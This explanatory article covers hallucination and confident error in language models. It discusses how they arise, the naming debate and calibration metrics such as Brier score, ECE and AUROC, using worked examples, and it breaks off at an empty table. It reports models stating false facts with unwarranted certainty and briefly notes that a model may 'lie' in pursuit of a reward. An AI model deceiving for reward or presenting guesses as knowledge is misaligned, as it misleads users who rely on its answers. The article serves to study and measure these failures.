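# Confident error in AI systems: hallucination, calibration and what understanding would require

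## What is a confident error?

A confident error is a wrong output that an AI system gives with high certainty. The certainty may be in a probability inside the system, in a number the system states, or only in the wording of the answer. The best-known cases come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a language model presents a plausible false statement as fact, researchers usually call it a hallucination.

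In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

All three dates are wrong, and they are confident errors because the prompt invited "I don't know", which would not have been an error, so giving a bare date instead amounts to claiming to know it. "Perhaps early July, though this is a guess" would have been just as wrong, but it would have shown the reader how little to rely on it. The prompt also asked for only the digits, which left no room for a hedged date, so the test is clearer evidence of a failure to abstain than of a habit of sounding certain. The replies also contradict each other, and since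 a person has one birthday, at least two of the three had to be wrong whatever the true date was. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that no stable answer lies behind them.

Three attempts with one model are only anecdotal evidence, but Kalai and colleagues got the same pattern from other systems when they asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT placed the work at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama at MIT in 2007. Each system gave a different title, and all the titles and years were wrong.

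### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that range from parts of words to whole phrases. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the philosopher Fisher (2024) compares to an address with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. "Dog" and "cat" might have the same value on a coordinate for being animate and different values on one for the sound the animal makes. The model then adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so that they represent "barks" in "the dog barks" as a verb rather than a plural noun. Finally, it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. After "The dog barks at the", both "cat" and "postman" are likely. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

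*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that ChatGPT can choose at random among the most probable tokens instead of always picking the top one, which imitates the variety of human writing. This randomness is how the same question about a person's birthday can produce three different dates.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it predicts the text more accurately. Pantsar and Fabry report that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 45 terabytes of training text and 175 billion parameters. The resulting base model has learned a distribution, which gives the probability of any stretch of text given what precedes it. Truth affects these probabilities only indirectly. "The capital of France is Paris" appears far more often than the same sentence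 with Berlin, so, as Fisher points out, the probable continuation is also the true one. A computer scientist's birthday is not repeated nearly as often, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate for such facts.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In the version that Pantsar and Fabry describe, developers use human feedback to make some kinds of answer more likely, aiming for fluent language, factual accuracy and the avoidance of harmful content. Accuracy is therefore an explicit goal of post-training, although it plays no direct part in next-token prediction.

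### Three things called confidence

The word "confidence" covers three quantities, and they can come apart within a single answer.

- **Token probability** is the figure that the model computes in order to choose its next token. Multiplying the figures for all the tokens of an answer, each conditional on the tokens before it, gives the probability that the model produces exactly that answer. Users of a chatbot normally never see it.
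- **A stated number** is a percentage in the text of the answer, as when a user asks how sure the model is and reads "90%".
- **Tone** is everything in the wording that suggests certainty or doubt, including the mere absence of a hedge. Precision belongs here as well. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in a written exam with "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn".

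Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, giving each about 0.3%. The program still prints one of them, and "3 July" looks as certain on the screen as "Paris" does in reply to a question where the model puts 99% on Paris. If the user then asks for a confidence percentage, the model generates the digits as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ties them to the 0.3%. An assistant may also say "I could be mistaken" before giving an answer whose token probability is close to 1. Token probability applies to a specific wording, so if a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", the figure for either one understates the total probability it gives to Paris as the answer.

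Confidence expressed as a number is calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The imaginary birthday model is also calibrated, because it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 and is right about once in 365 tries. Yet nearly every date it prints is a confident error in tone, because the date is wrong but stated confidently. A finding that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

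### What a false answer contradicts, and where it comes from

Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Specialists call such an error intrinsic because it contradicts the user's prompt, so a reader can catch it by rereading the question. The false birthday is an extrinsic error, which contradicts the outside world and has to be checked against another source.

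If many web pages repeat a popular misconception, a model that has learned their text well may consistently repeat it too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates such errors from arbitrary ones, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the program's random choices. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly said that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, a protein variant, and sometimes incorrectly said G12D. The birthday answers look arbitrary in the same way.

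Whether a copied misconception counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as any plausible falsehood, which includes these. They mention a common alternative, text not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which would exclude copied misconceptions because they appear in the training data. The distinction matters in practice because cleaner data would help prevent copied errors but wouldn't stop a model from making up a birthday that no text records.

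On the traditional definition, a liar states what he believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. To call the birthday answers lies, one would have to show that something inside the model marked 3 July as false while the model was printing it. The replies alone do not show this, and the three different dates suggest that there was no known date to conceal. The semantic-entropy paper allows that a model can "lie" in pursuit of a reward (the quotation marks are the paper's) or fail systematically at reasoning, and it objects to grouping all these mechanisms under one heading.

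### The dispute over the name

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses the example of Macbeth, whose eyes normally work well but show him a dagger that isn't there. The word thus implies that an ability to perceive the world has briefly failed. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. The American Philosophical Association's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025) criticises the word for suggesting a defect when the system may be working as its makers designed it. Pantsar and Fabry's account of software errors supports this criticism. A bug makes a program run in a way its programmers did not intend, but when a model gives a false birthday, its code is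 typically running as intended, predicting tokens the same way it does when it gives a true answer. Smith and colleagues grant that people understand the word and that it conveys how the model creates something. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perception.

Smith and colleagues would replace "hallucination" with "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. Doctors see it in dementia and after some brain injuries. The term implies that plausible material fills a gap, with no intent to deceive, which fits the birthday test fairly well. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word does not suggest models are conscious and is more considerate of people with mental illness. But the word still likens models to the human mind. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the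 likeness to observable behaviour, since a language model has no episodic memory in which a gap could open. Smith and colleagues go much further, comparing language models to a left brain hemisphere without the restraint of the right, and human supervisors to the missing right hemisphere. They offer no evidence for this from how models work, so it is better read as an image than as an explanation.

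"Confabulation" also has incompatible technical meanings. In the semantic-entropy paper, it means an arbitrary error, one that changes with the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist through any change at inference, when the trained model is in use, such as a misconception that no rewording or change of settings could correct. The sotorasib error fits only the first definition, because the model sometimes gets the answer right. The 2026 paper has a separate term, semantic illusion, which it illustrates with people who say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark although they know the ark was Noah's. *Confabulation* cites another use of the word, for a mismatch between the confidence of a model's output and what a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, indicates about truth.

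Calling a confident error "bullshit" attributes it to indifference to truth. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for the word in 2024, in the sense used in Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt contrasts the liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, with the bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to. What the bullshitter says may be true. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful without knowing or caring whether they do. Because a program may not intend to mislead anyone, Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires that intention, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

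Fisher doubts that even the soft version applies so easily to models, because indifference may itself be a state of mind. Even if indifference is only the lack of an attitude, a model would have to be a speaker to be an indifferent one. Wind that whistles "shhh" through the trees isn't bullshitting, because it isn't saying anything. Fisher therefore drops the speaker from the definition. In her sense, a model bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a factual claim it hasn't first assessed for truth.

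On this definition, bullshitting is a property that a given system may have or lack, and Fisher argues that suitable guardrails can remove it. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, including photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, the same prompt produced the reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher took this as a sign that the system had begun to check its possible outputs, but she left open what had caused the change and how stable it was. She was right to be cautious, since two conversations cannot rule out chance variation between replies. Her general argument does not depend on this example. The original, broader use of "bullshit" has a drawback for the study of errors, because it covers a model's true answers as well as its false ones and so does not distinguish between them.

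Pantsar and Fabry reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they hold that none of these metaphors improves anyone's grasp of chatbot mistakes. On the theory they adopt, a metaphor helps when a familiar domain maps onto a less familiar one. It fails if the two are too dissimilar, if nobody can supply a workable mapping, or if the supposedly familiar domain is itself obscure. They ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors here. The choice of name can affect where an engineer looks for a remedy. An engineer who thinks of the error as hallucination would look for faulty input, one who thinks of it as confabulation would look for missing information, and one who thinks of it as bullshit would look for the lack of any check on truth. In the birthday test the prompt contained nothing false or misleading, which makes faulty input the least promising of these. The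 other two diagnoses are compatible, since a model can lack the date and also lack anything that would stop it from printing one.

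## How is calibration measured?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that all the standard measures of calibration need two inputs for each answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong. Token probabilities and stated percentages supply the confidence directly, but when an answer expresses confidence only through its tone, someone has to convert that into a number. An answer that is half right fits neither verdict, so it has to be dealt with before any formula can be applied.

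Suppose a system answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It states 90% on 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 are right. Its average stated confidence is 78%, but 66% of its answers are right.

### The definition and the reliability diagram

The statistician Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, made the idea of a calibrated weather forecaster precise by requiring the match between stated probability and frequency of rain to hold at every probability the forecaster uses, over a very long run of forecasts. Written for answers, with C for the confidence and Z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is

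Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c for every confidence c that the system uses.

The example system meets the condition at 60% confidence, where 24 of 40 answers (60%) are right, but fails it at 90%, where only 70% are right.

A reliability diagram estimates this relationship from limited data. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, typically into 10 to 20 bins according to *Calibrate* (2022), and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The example yields one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7). Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, presented the same comparison as a table for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

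*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a plain reliability diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, addresses this by drawing two histograms under the curve, one showing the confidence of right answers and the other that of wrong answers.

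### Scores that reward honest reporting

To compare systems, researchers usually want a single number. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was looking for one that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Brier added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 24.6, which makes the Brier score 0.246. A system that stated 50% every time would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse.

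Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting their true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A little calculus shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the true probability that an answer is right is q, and the system states c. The expected penalty is

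L(c) = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

and its derivative is

L′(c) = −2q(1 − c) + 2(1 − q)c = 2(c − q).

The derivative is zero only at c = q, and the second derivative is 2, so this is the minimum. Rearranging the penalty gives L(c) = q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term is the same whatever the system reports, and the second is the extra penalty for misreporting. A system that states 90% when the true figure is 70% incurs an extra penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, per answer.

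Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and the outcome, its expected value would be q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c, a straight line in c. With q at 70%, that line is lowest at c = 1, so a system would minimize its expected penalty by claiming certainty, even though it would be wrong 30% of the time.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Gneiting traces it, under the name "ignorance score", to work by Good in 1952. The penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and the derivative of its expected value, −q/c + (1 − q)/(1 − c), is again zero at c = q. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain errors more heavily than Brier's rule does. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the penalty is 4.6 under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under Brier's rule. At 100%, the penalties are infinity and 1.

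This difference can reverse a ranking. Brier's rule puts the example system slightly ahead of a system that always states 50%, but the example system's logarithmic score is higher (worse), at 0.728 against 0.693. Both rules reward honesty, and the choice between them depends on how much worse a mistake becomes as the stated confidence nears 100%.

### Expected calibration error

Proper scores do not measure calibration on its own. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that developers already train neural networks to do well on proper scores, and the networks often come out miscalibrated anyway. Since Naeini and colleagues proposed it in 2015, expected calibration error (ECE) has become the usual way to put a number on the gap:

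ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

For each bin k, nₖ is the number of answers, accₖ is the share that are right and confₖ is the average confidence. The 90% bin holds 60% of the answers and has a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. The 60% bin holds the other 40% and has no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. On average, stated confidence and accuracy differ by 12 percentage points.

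ECE is easier to read than the Brier score, but it is not a strictly proper score. Suppose the system stated 66% on all 100 answers, 66 of which are right. Its ECE would be exactly 0, even though its stated confidence would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain as every day's forecast and is therefore calibrated without forecasting well.

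### Knowing which answers to trust

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). His decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the parts of the Brier score by scoring three sets of forecasts for the same events. The system's stated confidences score 0.246. It would have scored 0.222 if it had stated each group's observed accuracy, 70% or 60%, and 0.2244 if it had stated the overall accuracy of 66% every time.

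- **Reliability** is what the system loses by stating the wrong numbers: 0.246 − 0.222 = 0.024. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** is what it could gain by treating the groups differently: 0.2244 − 0.222 = 0.0024.
- **Uncertainty** is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, which depends only on how many answers are right.

The resolution is tiny because answers at 90% are right only slightly more often than answers at 60%. Separating them improves the system's Brier score by only a tenth as much as overconfidence worsens it, so the constant 66% scores better. But seeing 66% on every answer doesn't help a user who can check only some of them decide which to check.

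Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, unlike calibration, which is how closely the confidence matches how often the answers are right. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting ties as half a win, so it is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation. The example has 66 × 34 = 2,244 such pairs. The bet wins on 672, loses on 432 and ties on 1,140, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

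The name comes from a graph. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) plots the share of right answers that meet each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that meet it. A threshold of 90% keeps 64% of the example's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, so the curve at that point is only just above the diagonal that random guessing would produce.

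| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
| 66% throughout | 0 | 0.2244 | 0.641 | 0.50 |

Good discrimination can also go with poor calibration. If the system stated 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1 and its ECE 0.34. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder version of this in several open language models, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well despite a high ECE.

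*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which ECE misses a large difference between confidence signals. The study compared stated confidence, agreement in the model's behaviour and a signal from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which were not statistically distinguishable, but behavioural agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, which may explain some of the difference in resolution.

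Researchers disagree about whether calibration matters more than how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the actual values of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for the same reason, since the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of answers to a doctor needs only the ranking, while one that acts on any answer above 95% confidence needs that percentage to be accurate.

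Developers can also fix poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination. The forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always restore reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. In the example, printing 70% wherever the system now prints 90% brings the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.55. To raise the AUROC, the system would need better information about which answers are wrong. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious fault, at least where future questions resemble those used to fit the correction.

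A risk-coverage curve shows how much discrimination helps a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. At full coverage, the example system has a risk of 34%. If it answers only when its confidence is 90%, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 30%, so for every 100 questions it gives up 24 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones. If it reported 66% confidence in every answer, no confidence threshold could select the more accurate ones.

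*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated this trade-off for a system with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that the paper found typical for factual questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Systems with the same AUROC can have differently shaped ROC curves, so these figures show only the approximate scale of the loss for other models.

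### Where ECE misleads

Calibration is easy to measure in this example because the system uses only two confidence levels. Most systems produce a continuous range, so the result depends on how the researcher divides that range into bins. *Calibrate* shows the reliability diagram of a breast-cancer classifier changing markedly when the number of bins goes from 8 to 10. Bins can also have equal width or equal numbers of cases, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes, and the two methods can give different results.

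Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose that 36 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right instead of 24. A single wide bin would then show an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 78%, for an ECE of 0. Separate bins would show overconfidence of 20 points in one group and underconfidence of 30 points in the other, for an ECE of 0.24. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can never raise the true calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. They also tested an image classifier after adjusting its confidences with a smooth curve fitted to earlier results. With the usual 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

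Finer bins bring the opposite problem, because fewer answers fall into each. Even if the system's stated confidences of 70% and 60% matched its long-run accuracies, a fresh sample of 100 answers would rarely contain exactly 42 correct answers at 70% and 24 at 60%. ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error, so this perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. Small tests make well-calibrated systems look worse than they are, and adding bins increases this bias.

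The ECE can also change sharply when the predictions barely change, a problem that more data would not solve. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that gives both a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 49.9% and 50.1% respectively, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width bins, the measured value is 0 if the number of bins is odd, because both predictions share the middle bin, and about 0.5 if it is even.

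Kumar and colleagues treat the unbinned figure as the true calibration error, which binning underestimates, whereas Błasiok and colleagues say it greatly overstates how far the predictor is from calibration. They disagree about what the measure is for. The shift from 50% to 50.1% carries information, since it identifies the right case every time. But a user who takes the numbers at face value would act the same way on both, so for that user the predictor is effectively calibrated.

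Errors can also cancel across subjects. Suppose the 40 answers at 60% consist of 20 about history, of which 18 are right, and 20 about medicine, of which 6 are right. The group is still perfectly calibrated, because 24 of the 40 answers are right, but someone who asks only medical questions gets answers with 60% confidence that are right 30% of the time. Neither finer bins nor a larger sample would reveal this, because every answer has the same confidence. Dawid's remedy was to test forecasts on subsets chosen before the outcomes are known. For example, a forecaster who always gives the past frequency of rain may be calibrated overall but not on days that follow a rainy day.

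### The repairs and their costs

Kumar and colleagues adopted a small-sample correction from meteorology. It applies to the squared version of the error, which in the example is Murphy's reliability term of 0.024. The correction subtracts accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1), an estimate of what chance alone contributes, from each group's squared gap. This lowers the example's 0.024 to about 0.019. The sample size needed grows in proportion to the number of bins for the ordinary estimate, but only with the square root of that number for the corrected one. However, the corrected estimate can be negative for a well-calibrated system, and Kumar and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for ECE itself. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds a related bias in Murphy's decomposition, which makes the score that a system could reach after recalibration look too good.

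They also proposed changing the system so that its calibration error can be measured. Their method fits a smooth correction to the confidences, divides the results into bins with equal numbers of cases, and outputs only the average corrected value in each bin. Because there are finitely many possible outputs, a tester can check every one. On a standard set of small images, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of simple binning. It makes the confidences coarser, which can raise the Brier score, though only slightly if there are many bins.

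Błasiok and colleagues instead proposed a different quantity, the distance from calibration, which is the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. For the predictions of 49.9% and 50.1% this distance is 0.001, which matches the intuition that they are almost perfectly calibrated. They recommend two measures that track the distance, one based on randomly placed intervals and one on a smoothing function called the Laplace kernel. They advise researchers who keep ordinary bins to shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. The sum is an upper bound on the distance, but a loose one. With ten bins, the example's 0.12 becomes 0.22.

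Błasiok and colleagues proved that a measure based only on confidences and outcomes, without the questions, must leave a roughly quadratic gap between the smallest and largest distances from perfect calibration consistent with its result. An interval-based reading of 0.1, for instance, is compatible with a true distance anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) reports a related result by Gopalan and colleagues. For one variant of the distance, distinguishing large values from small ones requires a sample size that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which has no practical limit for a chatbot that accepts any question.

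Newer measures replace bins with smoothing. SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, averages the gap between confidence and outcome over neighbouring confidences and sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) considers it a crucial advantage that users have no setting to tune. Researchers can still choose the width for plots, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* fixed it at 0.05 for its diagrams. According to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), SmoothECE plots also omit sharpness, which is related to resolution, and this made two recalibration methods harder to compare. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths by adding random noise to the score from which the model computes its confidence. This removes the jumps and makes it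 possible to estimate the measure from data, but the researcher must choose the amount of noise, and less noise requires more data.

None of this smoothing helps the user with the medical questions. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses the problem by requiring calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once, but it takes far more graded answers. With ten bins in each of 20 subjects, a test of 2,000 answers leaves an average of ten answers per bin. If the true accuracy in a bin is 60%, the accuracy observed from ten answers will typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance.

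## Why does learning from text produce false statements?

A model may learn false statements from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make false statements even if every sentence in that text were true. They prove that a model whose probabilities roughly match its training text must do badly at producing true statements if it does badly at telling true statements from false ones. For some facts, such as a birthday that appears nowhere in the data, no learner can tell true statements from false ones better than chance.

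### From producing statements to judging them

Suppose a finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training distribution, p, gives each text a probability, which we assume is zero for errors. Pretraining fits the base model's distribution, p̂, to a sample from p. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, err = p̂(E).

So far, this rate could still be zero. A model that always prints "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites sentences from its error-free training data. The proof depends on both being poor estimates of p. A perfect copy of p would also make no errors, but learning one would take a prohibitive amount of data.

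Kalai and colleagues then define the Is-It-Valid problem, a test in which half the items come from p and are valid, while the other half come from E, with every error equally likely. Any language model can act as a classifier for this test. It labels a text valid if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items that it labels wrongly, then

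err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the gap between how often the model produces those texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the test gives it only 1/(2|E|), so the model produces the error at least twice as often as the test presents it. If the classifier rejects valid texts, they lie below the threshold, where the model must place about as much total probability as p does, to within δ. The valid texts there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the probability below the threshold must fall on errors.

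Suppose the training distribution consists of 1,000 equally common sentences, each giving a different person's birthday, and a learner has seen 800 of them. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid sentences and 364,000 errors. The learner puts 80% of its probability on the sentences it has seen and spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for the remaining 200 people. Each of these sentences gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every error, but it also rejects 200 true sentences. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The gap δ is 0, and the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, since a random date is occasionally right.

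### Why training keeps the gap small

The learner could avoid most of these errors by putting less probability on people it has not seen. The usual training objective discourages this. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p̂(x) over texts x from p. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give a short proof of what this does to δ. Multiply the probability of every text in A by 1 + α and rescale so that everything again sums to 1. The loss becomes

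ℓ(α) = L(p̂) + ln(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·ln(1 + α)

and its slope at α = 0 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ up to its sign. If δ is not zero, a small shift of probability into or out of A lowers the loss. A model at a minimum therefore has a δ of zero, provided that its parameters allow this kind of shift.

In the birthday example, a more cautious learner might put 95% of its probability on the 800 sentences it has seen. Its error rate would fall to 5%, but δ would rise to 0.15 and the loss would increase by about 0.14, so further training would reverse this change. A learner that only recited those sentences would make no errors, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to other true sentences that occur. Horokh and Rizzo find a δ close to 1 for the model that always prints "I don't know".

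This is a weak form of calibration, because δ compares the two distributions at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, though nearly everything it produces is false. This calibration also differs from the agreement between confidence and correctness that ECE measures. An assistant that declines whenever it lacks an answer may state its confidence reliably but be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people seldom write on the web that they don't know someone's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

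The evidence that real base models have a small δ is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Those results concern the probabilities of the answer options A to D, not of whole texts.

The proof covers any method of fitting a distribution to text, including one that produces whole documents at once. It therefore does not depend on next-word prediction, in which an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" commits the model to giving a date it has not learned.

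### Facts that appear only once

The same argument explains why base models rarely misspell words. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a learner can pick up from examples and apply to new text, so err_iiv is low. Birthdays follow no such pattern. In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and it determines how many examples a learner may need in the worst case. For birthdays, this dimension grows with each new person, because knowing a thousand birthdays does not help predict the next one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts, such as the publication date of *The Shining*, with systematic facts, which follow from rules.

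For arbitrary facts, the number seen only once can be used to estimate how much a learner has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear only once in the notebook. A sighting picked at random has a 20% chance of being the only one of its species. That is also a good estimate of the chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Alan Turing devised this method, now called the Good–Turing estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala connected it to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

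Kalai and colleagues extend that result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If the data gives the birthdays of 10 famous people 40 times each and those of 100 other people once each, 91% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 100/500, or 20%, because the denominator counts training examples, not people. This rate is an estimate of the share of further birthday statements that will concern people who do not appear in the training data.

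To get from the singleton rate to errors, they assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The learner's output cannot depend on answers it never saw, so one can imagine choosing those answers after training has finished. By then the classifier's labels can no longer change, and on unseen questions it does on average no better than a coin flip. Twice an error of one half is 1, so 2 · err_iiv comes to at least roughly the probability of the unseen facts, which sr estimates. With at least 99% probability,

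err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The theorem also gives an upper bound. If a calibrated learner memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly on the rest, abstaining as often as the training text does, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the two bounds give the following figures.

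| Training examples (N) | Lower bound for any learner | Upper bound for the memorizing learner |
|---|---|---|
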